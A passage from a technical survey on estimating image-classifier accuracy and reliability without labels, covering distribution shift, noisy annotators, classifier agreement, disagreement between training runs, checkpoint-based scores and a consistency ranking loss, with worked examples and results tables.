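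Assumptions about the shift can make accuracy identifiable again, but different assumptions give different answers. The following example is simpler than the one Garg and colleagues use. Half the patients in a labelled set of scans are ill. A shadow appears on 90% of ill patients' scans and 30% of healthy patients' scans, so 60% of all scans in the set show one. The model predicts illness whenever it finds a shadow, and its error rate is 20%. At a second hospital, which has no labels, only 36% of scans show a shadow.

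- Under label shift, the share of ill patients changes but illness looks the same on a scan. A shadow rate of 36% then means that 10% of patients are ill, and the model's error rate is 28%.
- Under covariate shift, the mix of scans changes but a given scan means the same thing. A patient with a shadow is still ill with probability 0.75 and one without with probability 0.125, so the error rate is 17%.

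The unlabelled scans fit both accounts equally well. Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift.

Semi-supervised learning usually assumes that the labelled and unlabelled images come from one distribution. In that case the proposition does not rule out estimating accuracy, because knowing $p_s(x,y)$ means knowing $p_t(y \mid x)$, and a random held-out sample gives an unbiased estimate. The reasoning about regions without labels still applies. A few dozen labels reveal little about $p(y \mid x)$ far from the labelled images, so the two worlds remain possible there. More labels from the same distribution will eventually include images from the missing cluster, whereas under shift even an infinite number of source labels may not help. Shift is the harder case, and a project faces it when it labels scans from one hospital and adds unlabelled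 scans from five others.

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical estimator, average thresholded confidence. It uses labelled held-out source images to find a confidence threshold such that the share of those images below it equals their error rate. The share of target images below the same threshold is then the estimate of the target error rate. In their tests, the estimator was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. Without distribution shift it adds little, because the share of unlabelled images below the threshold will be close to the held-out error rate used to set it, with the same sampling error.

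### Cheap labels that may be wrong

If accurate labels are too expensive, one might check the model against quick labels from people who make mistakes. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, work out when such labels are enough to determine ECE. They consider a two-class model whose score $z$ is its predicted probability of the positive class. ECE is the average gap between $z$ and the true share of positives among examples with that score.

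One annotator is not enough, because two accounts can fit the same answers exactly. In one counterexample, this happens when the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the annotator answers "positive" with probability $0.35 + 0.3z$.

| | Annotator's error rate | True share of positives at score $z$ | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First account | 20% on each class | $0.25 + 0.5z$ | 1/8 |
| Second account | 10% on each class | $0.3125 + 0.375z$ | 5/32 |

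In the first account, for instance, the annotator answers "positive" for 80% of true positives and 20% of true negatives, so the probability of a "positive" answer is $0.2 + 0.6(0.25 + 0.5z) = 0.35 + 0.3z$. Collecting more answers from the same annotator would estimate this line more precisely but would not distinguish an ECE of 12.5% from one of 15.6%.

Two annotators' answers alone are also not enough to determine their error rates. Suppose half the images are positive and the annotators agree on 62% of all images. Independent errors at rates of 20% and 30% would produce this agreement, but so would rates of 10% and 35%.

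With the model's scores, two annotators can be enough. The theorem splits the images into a low-score and a high-score group, at a threshold chosen in advance or on separate data, and requires the following:

- An annotator's error rates depend only on the true class, not on the model's score.
- Given the true class and the score, the two annotators err independently.
- Each annotator answers "positive" more often for true positives than for true negatives.
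- Both groups contain both classes, in different proportions.

There are then six unknowns: two error rates for each annotator and the share of positives in each group. The data also give six numbers, three for each group: how often each annotator answers "positive" and how often both do. Hanada and Futami prove that these numbers determine the unknowns uniquely. The model need not be calibrated, but if its scores barely separate the classes, the two groups have nearly the same share of positives and the estimates become unstable.

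With three annotators, the score groups are unnecessary. The independence and error-rate conditions still apply, both classes must occur, and each annotator's answers must depend on the true class. One must also know, for at least one annotator, whether they answer "positive" more often when the true class is positive or when it is negative. Otherwise, the answers would fit equally well with the two class names swapped.

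Once the error rates are known, the correction is simple. If an annotator answers "positive" for a share $a$ of true negatives and $b$ of true positives, one replaces each answer $A$, coded as 0 or 1, with

$$U = \frac{A - a}{b - a}$$

At any score, the average of $U$ equals the true share of positives. A single $U$ can lie below 0 or above 1, and its variance grows as $a$ and $b$ get closer together, so a careless annotator has to label many more images.

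The condition on error rates is the most likely to fail for images, since a blurred photograph can confuse both the annotator and the model. Hanada and Futami tested their method on CIFAR-10 photographs grouped into animals and vehicles, with three human labels each. Neither independence nor constant error rates was assured. Adjusting the model to match the raw human labels cut its ECE against those labels from 2.8% to 0.45% but increased its ECE against the original CIFAR-10 labels. The corrected ECE stayed close to the ECE measured with the original labels. This is encouraging, but the theory covers only two classes.

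### Treating classifiers as annotators

The mathematics does not require the annotators to be people. If several classifiers label the same unlabelled images and make independent mistakes, their agreement reveals how accurate they are. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, derive the relation for two classes. Code the predictions as +1 and −1, let $b$ be the share of positives minus the share of negatives, and let $\pi_i$ be classifier $i$'s accuracy averaged over the two classes. If classifiers $i$ and $j$ err independently given the true class, the covariance of their predictions is

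$$R_{ij} = (1-b^2)(2\pi_i - 1)(2\pi_j - 1)$$

With equally common classes, $b = 0$, and three classifiers give three equations for three unknown accuracies. Suppose each classifier is equally accurate on both classes. Then $R_{ij}$ is twice the agreement rate minus one. If the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of images, the covariances are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and

$$(2\pi_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{R_{12}R_{13}}{R_{23}} = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

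so the first classifier's accuracy is 90%. The other two come out at 80% and 70%. The square root could also be negative, which would make all three worse than chance, so Jaffe and colleagues assume that more than half of the classifiers beat chance. They can also estimate the class balance if it is unknown, provided that errors are independent across triples of classifiers as well as pairs.

With more than two classes, each class can be treated in turn as "this class or not". This gives the frequency of each class and each classifier's accuracy on it, which are enough to calculate overall accuracy. However, the means and pairwise covariances of these two-way splits provably do not, in general, determine which classes a classifier mistakes for which others.

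If two classifiers choose between the same two classes, have the same error rate $e$ and make independent errors, they disagree on a share $d = 2e(1-e)$ of images. We can then estimate their error rate without labels as $e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\sqrt{1-2d})$. Independence is a strong assumption for models that share a training set. The table shows the estimate for two classifiers that are each wrong on 20 of 100 images from two equally common classes, when their errors overlap to different degrees.

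| Errors | Both right | One wrong | Both wrong | Disagreement | Inferred error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64 | 32 | 4 | 32% | 20% |
| Mostly shared | 76 | 8 | 16 | 8% | 4% |
| Never shared | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% | 28% |

When the classifiers share most of their errors, they agree on 92 images, and the inferred error rate is about a fifth of the true one. Adding a third classifier doesn't correct this underestimate. If it is also wrong on 20 images and every pair agrees on 92, the method of Jaffe and colleagues estimates each classifier's accuracy at 96%, when it is actually 80%.

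Whenever two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. This bound holds whether or not their errors are independent. The disagreement rate gives no corresponding upper limit on how often both are wrong. In the two-worlds example, models trained on the same labels might all predict "cat" for the unlabelled cluster, and in world B they would all be wrong.

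In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014) used agreement rates among several classifiers to estimate their accuracy, and reported estimates within a few percentage points of the true values on two real datasets. A later paper with the same title, by Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), adds logical constraints between classes. If one classifier labels a phrase as a city and another labels it as an animal, at least one must be wrong. On two sets of noun-phrase categories, adding constraints reduced the error of the estimates by 42% and 49% compared with the 2014 method. Without constraints, replacing every error rate $e$ with $1-e$ and reversing all the true labels would fit the data equally well, so this approach also has to assume that most classifiers beat chance.

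Such constraints would help less in ordinary image classification. A softmax classifier picks one class per image, so it cannot label an image as both a cat and a ship. A hierarchy could still expose mistakes, for example if the classifier labeled an image as a cat and a separate model labeled it as a vehicle.

### Ensembles trained to disagree with mistakes

Instead of hoping that errors are independent, one can train models specifically to expose them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, keep the original model fixed and train a group of check models on the same labelled data. The procedure then repeats three steps:

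1. It marks an unlabelled image as a mistake if the majority vote of the check models differs from the original model's prediction.
2. It gives each marked image the majority vote as a pseudo-label.
3. It trains new check models on the labelled images and, with a small weight, on the marked ones.

The estimated accuracy is the share of images still unmarked after a few rounds, usually five. The pseudo-labels need not be correct, because they are there to keep the check models disagreeing with the original model on the marked images.

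Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate is close to the true accuracy under three conditions. The check models must rarely err where the original model is right, mostly disagree with it on images already marked, and either be right or disagree among themselves on its remaining mistakes. Only the second condition can be verified without labels. In the unlabelled cluster of the two-worlds example, check models that all predict "cat" satisfy the conditions in world A but violate them in world B. Check models that disagree there would violate them in world A, where the original model is right. Relying on the conditions therefore means assuming which world one is in.

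The method can work very well, depending on the type of check model. On 19 corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, estimates based on the original model's average confidence were off by 35 points on average. Check models trained from different random starting weights reduced this error to 15 points, and those trained to give the labelled and unlabelled images similar internal features reduced it to 2. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, random starts did better, with an error of 1.5 points compared with 3.5 for feature matching. Chen and colleagues explain that feature matching works less well when class frequencies differ between training and test data, and that choosing the right type of check model takes some prior knowledge of the data. Their experiments used shifted test data, not small labelled sets, so they don't show how well the check models would work with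 four labels per class.

### Disagreement between two training runs

The simplest proposal needs only one extra training run. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same network twice with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of updating a network on small random batches. They found that the share of unlabelled test images on which the two runs disagreed was close to the test error. The table gives averages for networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

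| What differed between the runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Disagreement was only about three points below the error rate. This is surprising because two runs with an error rate of 34% could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 68% of the images, and one would expect runs that share all their training images to make mostly the same mistakes and seldom disagree.

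Jiang and colleagues' explanation is calibration of the whole collection of possible runs, not of a single network. Let $\tilde h_k(x)$ be the share of runs that predict class $k$ for image $x$. Suppose that, for every class $k$ and every value $q$, a fraction $q$ of the images with $\tilde h_k(x) = q$ belong to class $k$. Their theorem states that the expected disagreement between two runs then equals the expected test error.

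For two classes, cats and dogs, calibration implies that the error rate equals the rate at which two runs disagree. Consider the images that a fraction $q$ of runs classify as cats. Two random runs disagree on such an image with probability $2q(1-q)$. If the runs are calibrated, a fraction $q$ of these images are cats, which a random run misclassifies with probability $1-q$. The rest are dogs, which it misclassifies with probability $q$. The total error rate is $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$, the same as the disagreement rate. With $q = 0.9$, both are 18%.

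The equality fails if the runs are collectively overconfident. Suppose 90% of runs predict "cat" but only 70% of the images are cats. Disagreement is still 18%, but the error rate is $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9$, or 34%. A second theorem shows that the gap between expected disagreement and expected error is at most a calibration error summed over all classes. For runs that differed only in their starting weights, this limit was 9.8 points and the actual gap was 3.0 points.

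Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. The theorem guarantees an accurate estimate only if the runs are calibrated on the data in question, and checking that requires labels for the same data, which could be used to measure the test error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this in the published version but suggest that calibration may be safe to assume when the test data come from the training distribution.

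Kirsch and Gal also show that there is less to the theorem than its proof suggests. Averaged over runs, the disagreement rate is

$$1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \tilde h_k(x)^2\right]$$

which is the error rate that the collection of runs would have if its own probabilities were correct. To say that disagreement equals test error is therefore to say that predicted error equals actual error, which is already a form of calibration. The same formula applies to the softmax probabilities of a single network. For the logits 3, 1 and 0 it gives a predicted error of 27%, and for 6, 2 and 0 it gives 4%, so inflated logits distort this estimate just as they distort confidence.

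Kirsch and Gal then tested whether calibration holds steady, using 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. As they included images on which the networks disagreed more, every measure of calibration worsened, even on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. The theorem's limit on the gap between disagreement and error is therefore loosest where the model is least certain. However, the actual gap levelled off, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. Kirsch and Gal accept that this pattern is real and conclude that the calibration measures do not explain it.

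Disagreement between runs may also track the error rate when labels are few. It did when Jiang and colleagues trained on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, where the error rate was as high as 50% to 60% in their hardest settings. For runs trained on the same images, the error rate was within about 30% of the disagreement rate. If disagreement is 38%, the error rate could be 50%, a gap of about 12 points. A random sample of about 70 held-out labels would give a similar margin without requiring the runs to be calibrated.

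The relation also generally held for pretrained networks. Jiang and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet, trained them further on one style from a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and tested them on each style. Disagreement between networks roughly matched the error rate in all but three combinations of training and test style.

These networks learned from true labels only. The theorem applies to any training procedure with a random element, including FixMatch, but the calibration it requires may not hold when training uses pseudo-labels. If several runs start from the same 40 labels and misclassify the same cluster early on, each can reinforce the mistake on its own, and the runs will agree on it. The disagreement rate also matches the error rate only over the whole test set. It is higher than the error rate for many individual images and lower for many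 others, so an accurate overall estimate does not by itself make disagreement a good confidence score for a single image.

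## Choosing a signal of reliability that needs no labels

Some quantities computed without labels tend to be higher for correct predictions, often enough to rank images well, though they cannot prove that any prediction is right. Most of them measure whether the predicted class stays the same under changes that should not affect it, such as a different training epoch, view of the image or set of random starting weights. If an image lies far from the boundary between classes, small changes rarely alter its predicted class, and the prediction is also more likely to be right.

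### From forgotten examples to training consistency

The idea began with labelled images in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) recorded whether a network classified each training image correctly every time it came up. They counted a forgetting event whenever the network got an image wrong after getting it right the time before. On CIFAR-10, the network learned 31.3% of the training images and never forgot them in any of five training runs. These tended to be easy images, such as a plane against a clear sky, while the most often forgotten images were ambiguous or unusual. The counts were similar from run to run, with an average correlation of 0.89, so they mostly reflect the image rather than chance.

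Counting forgetting events requires true labels. Li and colleagues avoid this by comparing each prediction with the model's previous prediction for the same image. If $\hat y_i^t$ is the class that the model predicts for image $i$ after epoch $t$, and training lasts $T$ epochs, the training consistency of the image is

$$c_i = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_i^{t} = \hat y_i^{t+1}\right]$$

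They also tried three summaries that ignore the order of the predictions. Let $r_{i,y}$ be the share of epochs in which the model assigns image $i$ to class $y$. The summaries are the largest share, $\max_y r_{i,y}$; the entropy, $-\sum_y r_{i,y}\ln r_{i,y}$, which is zero if the model always predicts the same class; and the margin, which is the gap between the two largest shares.

Suppose a model trains for ten epochs and at the end classifies four unlabelled images as cats. For comparison, the last column gives the correctness frequency, the share of epochs in which the prediction matched the true class. In practice, nobody could compute this for an unlabelled image.

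| Image | Predictions | True class | Consistency | Largest share | Entropy | Margin | Correctness frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat ten times | cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | dog and cat in turn | cat | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | dog three times, then cat seven times | cat | 8/9 | 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| D | cat ten times | dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All four label-free signals rank B last and C above it, which seems reasonable. But they also rank D, the only mistake, level with A at the top, which is the worst effect of removing the labels. Toneva and colleagues treat an image that the network never learns as if it had been forgotten infinitely often, so D would come last in their ordering.

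Of the four signals, only consistency depends on the order of the predictions. If the model had predicted "dog" for five epochs and then "cat" for five, the largest share, entropy and margin would be the same as for B, but the consistency would be 8/9. None of the four usefully reflects whether a change came early or late. If the model had called C a dog for nine epochs and a cat only in the tenth, C's consistency would still be 8/9. Its largest share would rise from 0.7 to 0.9, although that share would belong to "dog" and the final answer would have lasted only one epoch.

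### Consistency compared with softmax

To test consistency directly, Li and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 labels and ranked its predictions on the other 40,000 training images. E-AURC, which measures the excess error from imperfect ranking, was 29.1 for the largest softmax probability and 17.6 for consistency (both scaled by the same factor), a reduction of 39%. Higher accuracy can't explain the reduction, because both rankings used the same classifier.

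Consistency ranked the images better than softmax throughout training, and better than the largest share, entropy and margin at every epoch shown. This is probably because the model improves as it trains, so early predictions are weak evidence against its final one, and consistency counts a single early switch as one change, however many epochs came before it. Correctness frequency ranked best overall, as expected, because it is computed from the true labels.

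This is good evidence that consistency carries information that softmax lacks, but the test used 1,000 labels per class and a network trained only on the labelled images. A pseudo-label loss such as FixMatch's should make both right and wrong predictions more stable, so consistency may separate them less well. Li and colleagues expect their approach to extend to methods that train on unlabelled images, but this comparison did not test that.

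Labelled images have higher consistency than unlabelled ones because the network fits their labels. A consistency of 0.95 may therefore be low for a labelled image but high for an unlabelled one, so a cut-off chosen on the labelled images would be misleading.

Storing the signal takes little memory, just one class and one counter per image, but computing it may take a lot of computation. A model trained on 2,500 labels would have to classify 47,500 more images after every epoch, 19 times as many as it trains on. FixMatch already classifies unlabelled images during training, so reusing those predictions would require no extra classification, but random augmentation would then cause some of the changes of class. *TiDAL* (Kye, 2023) avoids tracking a large unlabelled collection by training an extra module to predict how the model would behave on each image during training.

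### Averaging over checkpoints and dropout passes

Consistency, as Li and colleagues use it, can be computed only for images that the model classified throughout training. Saving checkpoints (copies of the network's weights) during training removes this limit, because a new image can later be run through each of them.

Geifman and colleagues found a reason to use earlier checkpoints even when the final model is more accurate. They took the 5,000 CIFAR-100 validation images on which a final model was most confident and measured how well its softmax scores ranked them at each epoch of training. The ranking improved until around epoch 130 and then got worse, and the final model's ranking was among the poorest. On the 5,000 least confident images, the ranking kept improving to the end. Their explanation is that a network learns easy images early, and later training on the hard ones disturbs its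 confidence in the easy ones.

One of their methods chooses the best checkpoint for each image, but it needs an extra labelled set. The other needs no additional labels and averages the scores from several checkpoints. If $\hat y$ is the final model's prediction and $p^{(m)}_{\hat y}(x)$ is the probability that checkpoint $m$ gives to that class, the score from $M$ checkpoints is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p^{(m)}_{\hat y}(x)$$

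Dropout produces similar variants from a single set of weights. It switches off random units of the network during training, and if it stays on afterwards, each pass over the same image gives a slightly different answer. The same formula then averages over passes. One can also use the variance,

$$v(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(p^{(m)}_{\hat y}(x) - s(x)\right)^2$$

which distinguishes cases that the average treats alike. Three passes giving 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have the same average as three giving 0.7, but a variance of 0.08 instead of zero.

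Li and colleagues compared both approaches with softmax at several label counts. The table gives E-AURC on test images.

| Data | Labels | Softmax | 30 checkpoints | 50 dropout passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 0.065 | 0.063 | 0.072 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | 0.159 | 0.158 | 0.165 |
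| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 0.133 | 0.119 | 0.141 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 0.091 | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 0.039 | 0.034 | 0.035 |

On CIFAR-10, averaging checkpoints reduced E-AURC by 44% with the full set of labels but by only 3% with 2,500, which is less than the variation between runs. Dropout had a slightly worse E-AURC than softmax with 2,500 labels on CIFAR-10, and a worse one with every reduced label set on CIFAR-100. It was also less accurate in those cases, which raises E-AURC somewhat by itself. Both methods may do poorly with few labels because all the checkpoints and dropout passes come from one network that learned from the same 2,500 images, so they probably share many of its mistakes.

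Skin-lesion segmentation is an exception. With 125 labelled images, averaging checkpoints cut E-AURC from 0.031 to 0.018, while dropout cut it only to 0.027. Each image has about 49,000 labelled pixels, so the shortage of labels may be less severe than it seems, even though neighbouring pixels are very similar.

### Disagreement with the final model

Checkpoints can also supply a score based on predicted classes, like consistency, but for images that played no part in training. Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics*, count how often earlier checkpoints disagree with the final model and give late disagreements more weight:

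$$g(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{k}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y^{t}(x) \ne \hat y^{T}(x)\right]$$

A higher value means the prediction is less reliable. Values of $k$ between 1 and 3 worked best in their experiments. With $k = 2$ and a checkpoint at each of the ten epochs in the example, the score is 0 for A and D, 0.14 for C and 1.65 for B. If the model had switched C from "dog" to "cat" only in the last epoch, C's score would be 2.85, the worst of all. Unlike consistency, the weighted score therefore penalizes late changes more than early ones, but it does not help with D.

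Their tests used fully labelled training sets. On CIFAR-10, they compared the score with softmax and with an ensemble of ten separately trained networks. The table shows accuracy on the images that each method accepted.

| Coverage | Softmax | Checkpoint disagreement | Ten networks | Disagreement within each of ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 80% | 98.1% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
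| 50% | 98.6% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

Below about 70% coverage, selecting more strictly by softmax confidence hardly raised accuracy, and 1.3% of the most confident 10% of predictions were still wrong. This fits Geifman and colleagues' finding that a final model ranks its most confident predictions poorly. Selecting by checkpoint disagreement removed nearly all of these errors and worked about as well as using ten networks, but took only one training run.

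This mostly saves computation during training, because every checkpoint still has to classify each new image. Rabanser and colleagues found that 25 to 50 checkpoints gave good results at all levels of coverage, and that ten were enough if the model abstained on no more than 30% to 50% of the images.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis that includes the method, uses a linear classifier trained on two clouds of points to show how the method differs from softmax. As the clouds overlap more, the final classifier remains confident over large areas where the classes are mixed. But its boundary moves during training, so the checkpoints disagree in those areas and the score marks them as unreliable.

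An earlier version of the work, *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2022), adds a comparison with dropout. At an error rate of about 1% on CIFAR-10, softmax could accept 79.1% of images, dropout 79.9% and a weighted average of checkpoint disagreements 86.4%. Dropout helped much less here than in the fully labelled experiment by Li and colleagues, though the networks differed.

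These gains may not carry over to small labelled sets. In Li and colleagues' experiments, averaging checkpoints also worked well with full labels but made almost no difference with 2,500 labels. Scores based on class changes use the checkpoints differently and might do better, but the closest evidence for that is the consistency test, which used 10,000 labels.

### The average pseudo-margin

Predicted classes do not show how narrowly one class beat another. If a model chose "cat" over "dog" by a tiny margin in every epoch, the image would still have a consistency of 1. Images also often tie, because consistency can take only 300 different values over 300 epochs, and a collection may contain tens of thousands of images.

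MarginMatch, a semi-supervised method that Sosea and Caragea published in 2023, uses logits to measure the size of the lead. As Rahman and colleagues describe it, the pseudo-margin of class $c$ at iteration $s$ is its logit minus the largest logit among the other classes, and the average pseudo-margin is the mean over the iterations so far:

$$\text{APM}_c^t(x) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\left(z_c^s(x) - \max_{j\ne c} z_j^s(x)\right)$$

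Here $c$ is the current pseudo-label, so an earlier iteration in which another class led contributes a negative margin. If the pseudo-label is "cat" and its margins over three iterations were −1, 2 and 5, the average is 2. An image on which "cat" led by 0.1 every time has an average of only 0.1, although its predictions were more consistent.

The running calculation needs one stored number per class for every image, because the pseudo-label may change. This is trivial for CIFAR-10 but comes to more than a billion numbers for ImageNet. Rahman and colleagues replace the plain mean with a moving average to give recent iterations more influence:

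$$\text{APM}_c^t = \frac{\delta}{1+t}\,\text{PM}_c^t + \left(1-\frac{\delta}{1+t}\right)\text{APM}_c^{t-1}, \qquad \delta = 0.997$$

where $\text{PM}_c^t$ is the latest pseudo-margin. With this value of $\delta$, however, the formula gives nearly equal weight to every iteration, so it behaves much like the plain mean.

Averaging pseudo-margins over training gives some protection against inflated confidence because it includes margins from before the logits grew. But pseudo-label training can also widen the margins of wrong predictions. If the model adopts a wrong class early and training reinforces it, the image's average pseudo-margin will grow, and the image will rank above correctly classified images with smaller averages. Consistency has a maximum of 1, so a reinforced mistake can tie with the most stable correct predictions but cannot rank above them.

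### Agreement between views and between networks

Another approach leaves the model alone and alters the image. Take $M$ random views $v_1(x), \dots, v_M(x)$ and compute the share on which the predicted class stays the same:

$$a(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y(v_m(x)) = \hat y(x)\right]$$

Comparing a model's predictions on altered copies of an image works on any image, needs no checkpoints and requires $M$ extra predictions. If the prediction for a photograph of a cat changes to "dog" whenever the colours change, it deserves little trust. But a model can also be wrong for a reason that the alterations don't remove. If it calls every animal on a sofa a cat, flipping and shifting the picture will leave the sofa in view and the prediction unchanged.

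Methods such as FixMatch train the model to give the same answer on different views, which weakens this signal. With only two views, $a(x)$ is almost a yes-or-no score, and most of the images selected for training would share the top value because the views usually agree.

Replacing the views with separately trained networks gives the ensemble version:

$$a(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[h_m(x) = f(x)\right]$$

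where $f$ is the model under examination and $h_1, \dots, h_M$ are the other networks. Each one needs its own training run. Chen and colleagues mark a prediction as a mistake when this share falls below a threshold. They observe that networks trained on the same labels usually agree with $f$ where it is right, but they may also agree where it is wrong. A mistake shows up only if most of the networks get the image right or their answers scatter. Suppose $f$ calls a dog a cat. If five other networks answer "dog", "fox", "dog", "ship" and "cat", the agreement is only 20%. If they all answer "cat", it is 100%.

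Ensembles more commonly average their networks' softmax probabilities. On fully labelled CIFAR-10, Rabanser and colleagues found that an ensemble of ten networks ranked images better than one network's softmax score. An ensemble can fail with very few labels. Li and colleagues tried to predict the five-year survival of lung cancer patients from tissue slides, using 120 labelled slides. The expected AURC of a random ordering is again the error rate.

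| Score | Error rate | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.384 | 0.419 |
| Ensemble | 0.380 | 0.387 |
| Dropout | 0.372 | 0.351 |

Softmax and the ensemble did no better than random ordering, and dropout did only slightly better. The test set had just 158 slides, so the differences between the methods are uncertain. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that comparing several networks will reveal their mistakes when all of them were trained on the same few examples.

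### Predictions that are stable and wrong

Every signal in this section can give its best scores to wrong predictions, because a prediction can be stable without being correct. The signals differ in the kind of stability that lets a mistake go undetected, how much computation they need, and whether they work on new images.

| Signal | Extra cost | Image not seen in training | Mistakes that still score well |
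|---|---|---|---|
| Training consistency | One prediction per image per epoch | Only with saved checkpoints | The same wrong class in nearly every epoch |
| Largest share, entropy and margin of predicted classes | The same, with a count for each class | Only with saved checkpoints | One class in nearly every epoch, even if the final prediction is a different, wrong one |
| Checkpoint average | Storage and one prediction per checkpoint | Yes | A wrong class with high probability at most checkpoints |
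| Checkpoint disagreement | Storage and one prediction per checkpoint | Yes | A wrong class that the model settled on early |
| Average pseudo-margin | Logits at each iteration, with one average per class | Only with saved checkpoints | A wrong class with a large lead in logits |
| Agreement between views | One prediction per view | Yes | A misleading feature that survives the alterations |
| Dropout | One prediction per pass | Yes | A wrong class that hardly depends on which units are off |
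| Ensemble | One training run and one prediction per network | Yes | A mistake that all the networks make |

Consistency has the strongest direct evidence for unlabelled images already used in training, and it takes little extra computation if the model classifies them anyway. For new images, checkpoint disagreement takes the least computation of the substitutes that measure something similar. Li and colleagues instead train the model to give softmax scores that rank images in the same order as their consistency, so a new image needs only one prediction.

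Combining signals can catch some mistakes that a single signal misses. In Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, the combination of checkpoints and ten networks was the strongest method overall. But combining signals helps only with mistakes that are unstable across epochs, views or networks. In the earlier example of an unlabelled cluster of dogs that the model classifies as cats, the prediction could stay the same across all three. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 version that predictions can settle on the wrong class, in which case accepting the prediction lets an error through. They also note the opposite case, in which the final prediction is right even though the earlier ones never settled, so rejecting the image lowers coverage without preventing an error.

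Confirmation bias makes stable mistakes more likely, and active learning may not correct them. If a person labels only the images with the lowest confidence, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, an image with a stable wrong prediction will be among the last to receive a label. Choosing some of the images at random, including ones with high scores, can reveal these mistakes.

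## Training a model to rank its own predictions

Training consistency ranks unlabelled images better than the softmax score does, but a new image has no training history from which to compute it. Li and colleagues therefore add a term to the training loss that pushes the softmax scores towards the same order as the consistencies, hoping that this order carries over to new images.

### Ranking by how often the model was right

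The method extends the correctness ranking loss, which needs labels and was introduced in *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2020). That loss takes its target from correctness frequency, the share of epochs in which the model classified an image correctly. Because it includes the early epochs, this share stays lower for hard images even after the network has fitted every image. Moon and colleagues treat it as a rough stand-in for the probability of being right, but not as a proper statistical estimate, since predictions from successive epochs are not independent.

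Let $\rho_i$ be the correctness frequency of image $i$ and $\kappa_i$ the model's confidence in its prediction. For a pair with $\rho_i > \rho_j$, the loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ (\rho_i - \rho_j) - (\kappa_i - \kappa_j)\bigr)$$

The ranking loss for a pair of images is zero when their confidences differ in the same direction as their frequencies of correct classification, and by at least as much. The loss is also zero when the frequencies are equal, because modern networks classify most training images correctly almost from the start and ordering those images would teach the model little.

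A batch of 128 images contains 8,128 pairs. To save computation, Moon and colleagues pair each image only with the next one in the batch, and the last with the first, which gives 128 pairs. The counts come from predictions the model makes anyway during training, so the method adds little computation.

With all labels available, training with the new loss gave a lower AURC than ordinary training in all nine combinations of dataset and architecture, and the lowest of the five methods compared in six of them. The other methods included dropout and checkpoint averaging, which need several predictions per image. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary network's ranking got worse once the network began to overfit, whereas the ranking of a network trained with the new loss kept improving.

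### Replacing correctness with consistency

In the running example, the correctness loss can use only the 2,500 labelled images. Li and colleagues keep the form of the pair loss but replace correctness frequency with training consistency, $c_i$, which is available for all 50,000. The consistency ranking loss is

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \sum_{s}\ \sum_{i:\, c_i < c_s} \max\bigl(0,\ (c_s - c_i) - (\kappa_s - \kappa_i)\bigr)$$

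Suppose one image has a consistency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.95, and another has a consistency of 0.4 and a confidence of 0.90. The confidences are in the right order, but they differ by only 0.05 while the consistencies differ by 0.5, so the loss for the pair is 0.45. The loss would be zero for confidences of 0.95 and 0.45, or of 0.80 and 0.30, because it depends only on the differences.

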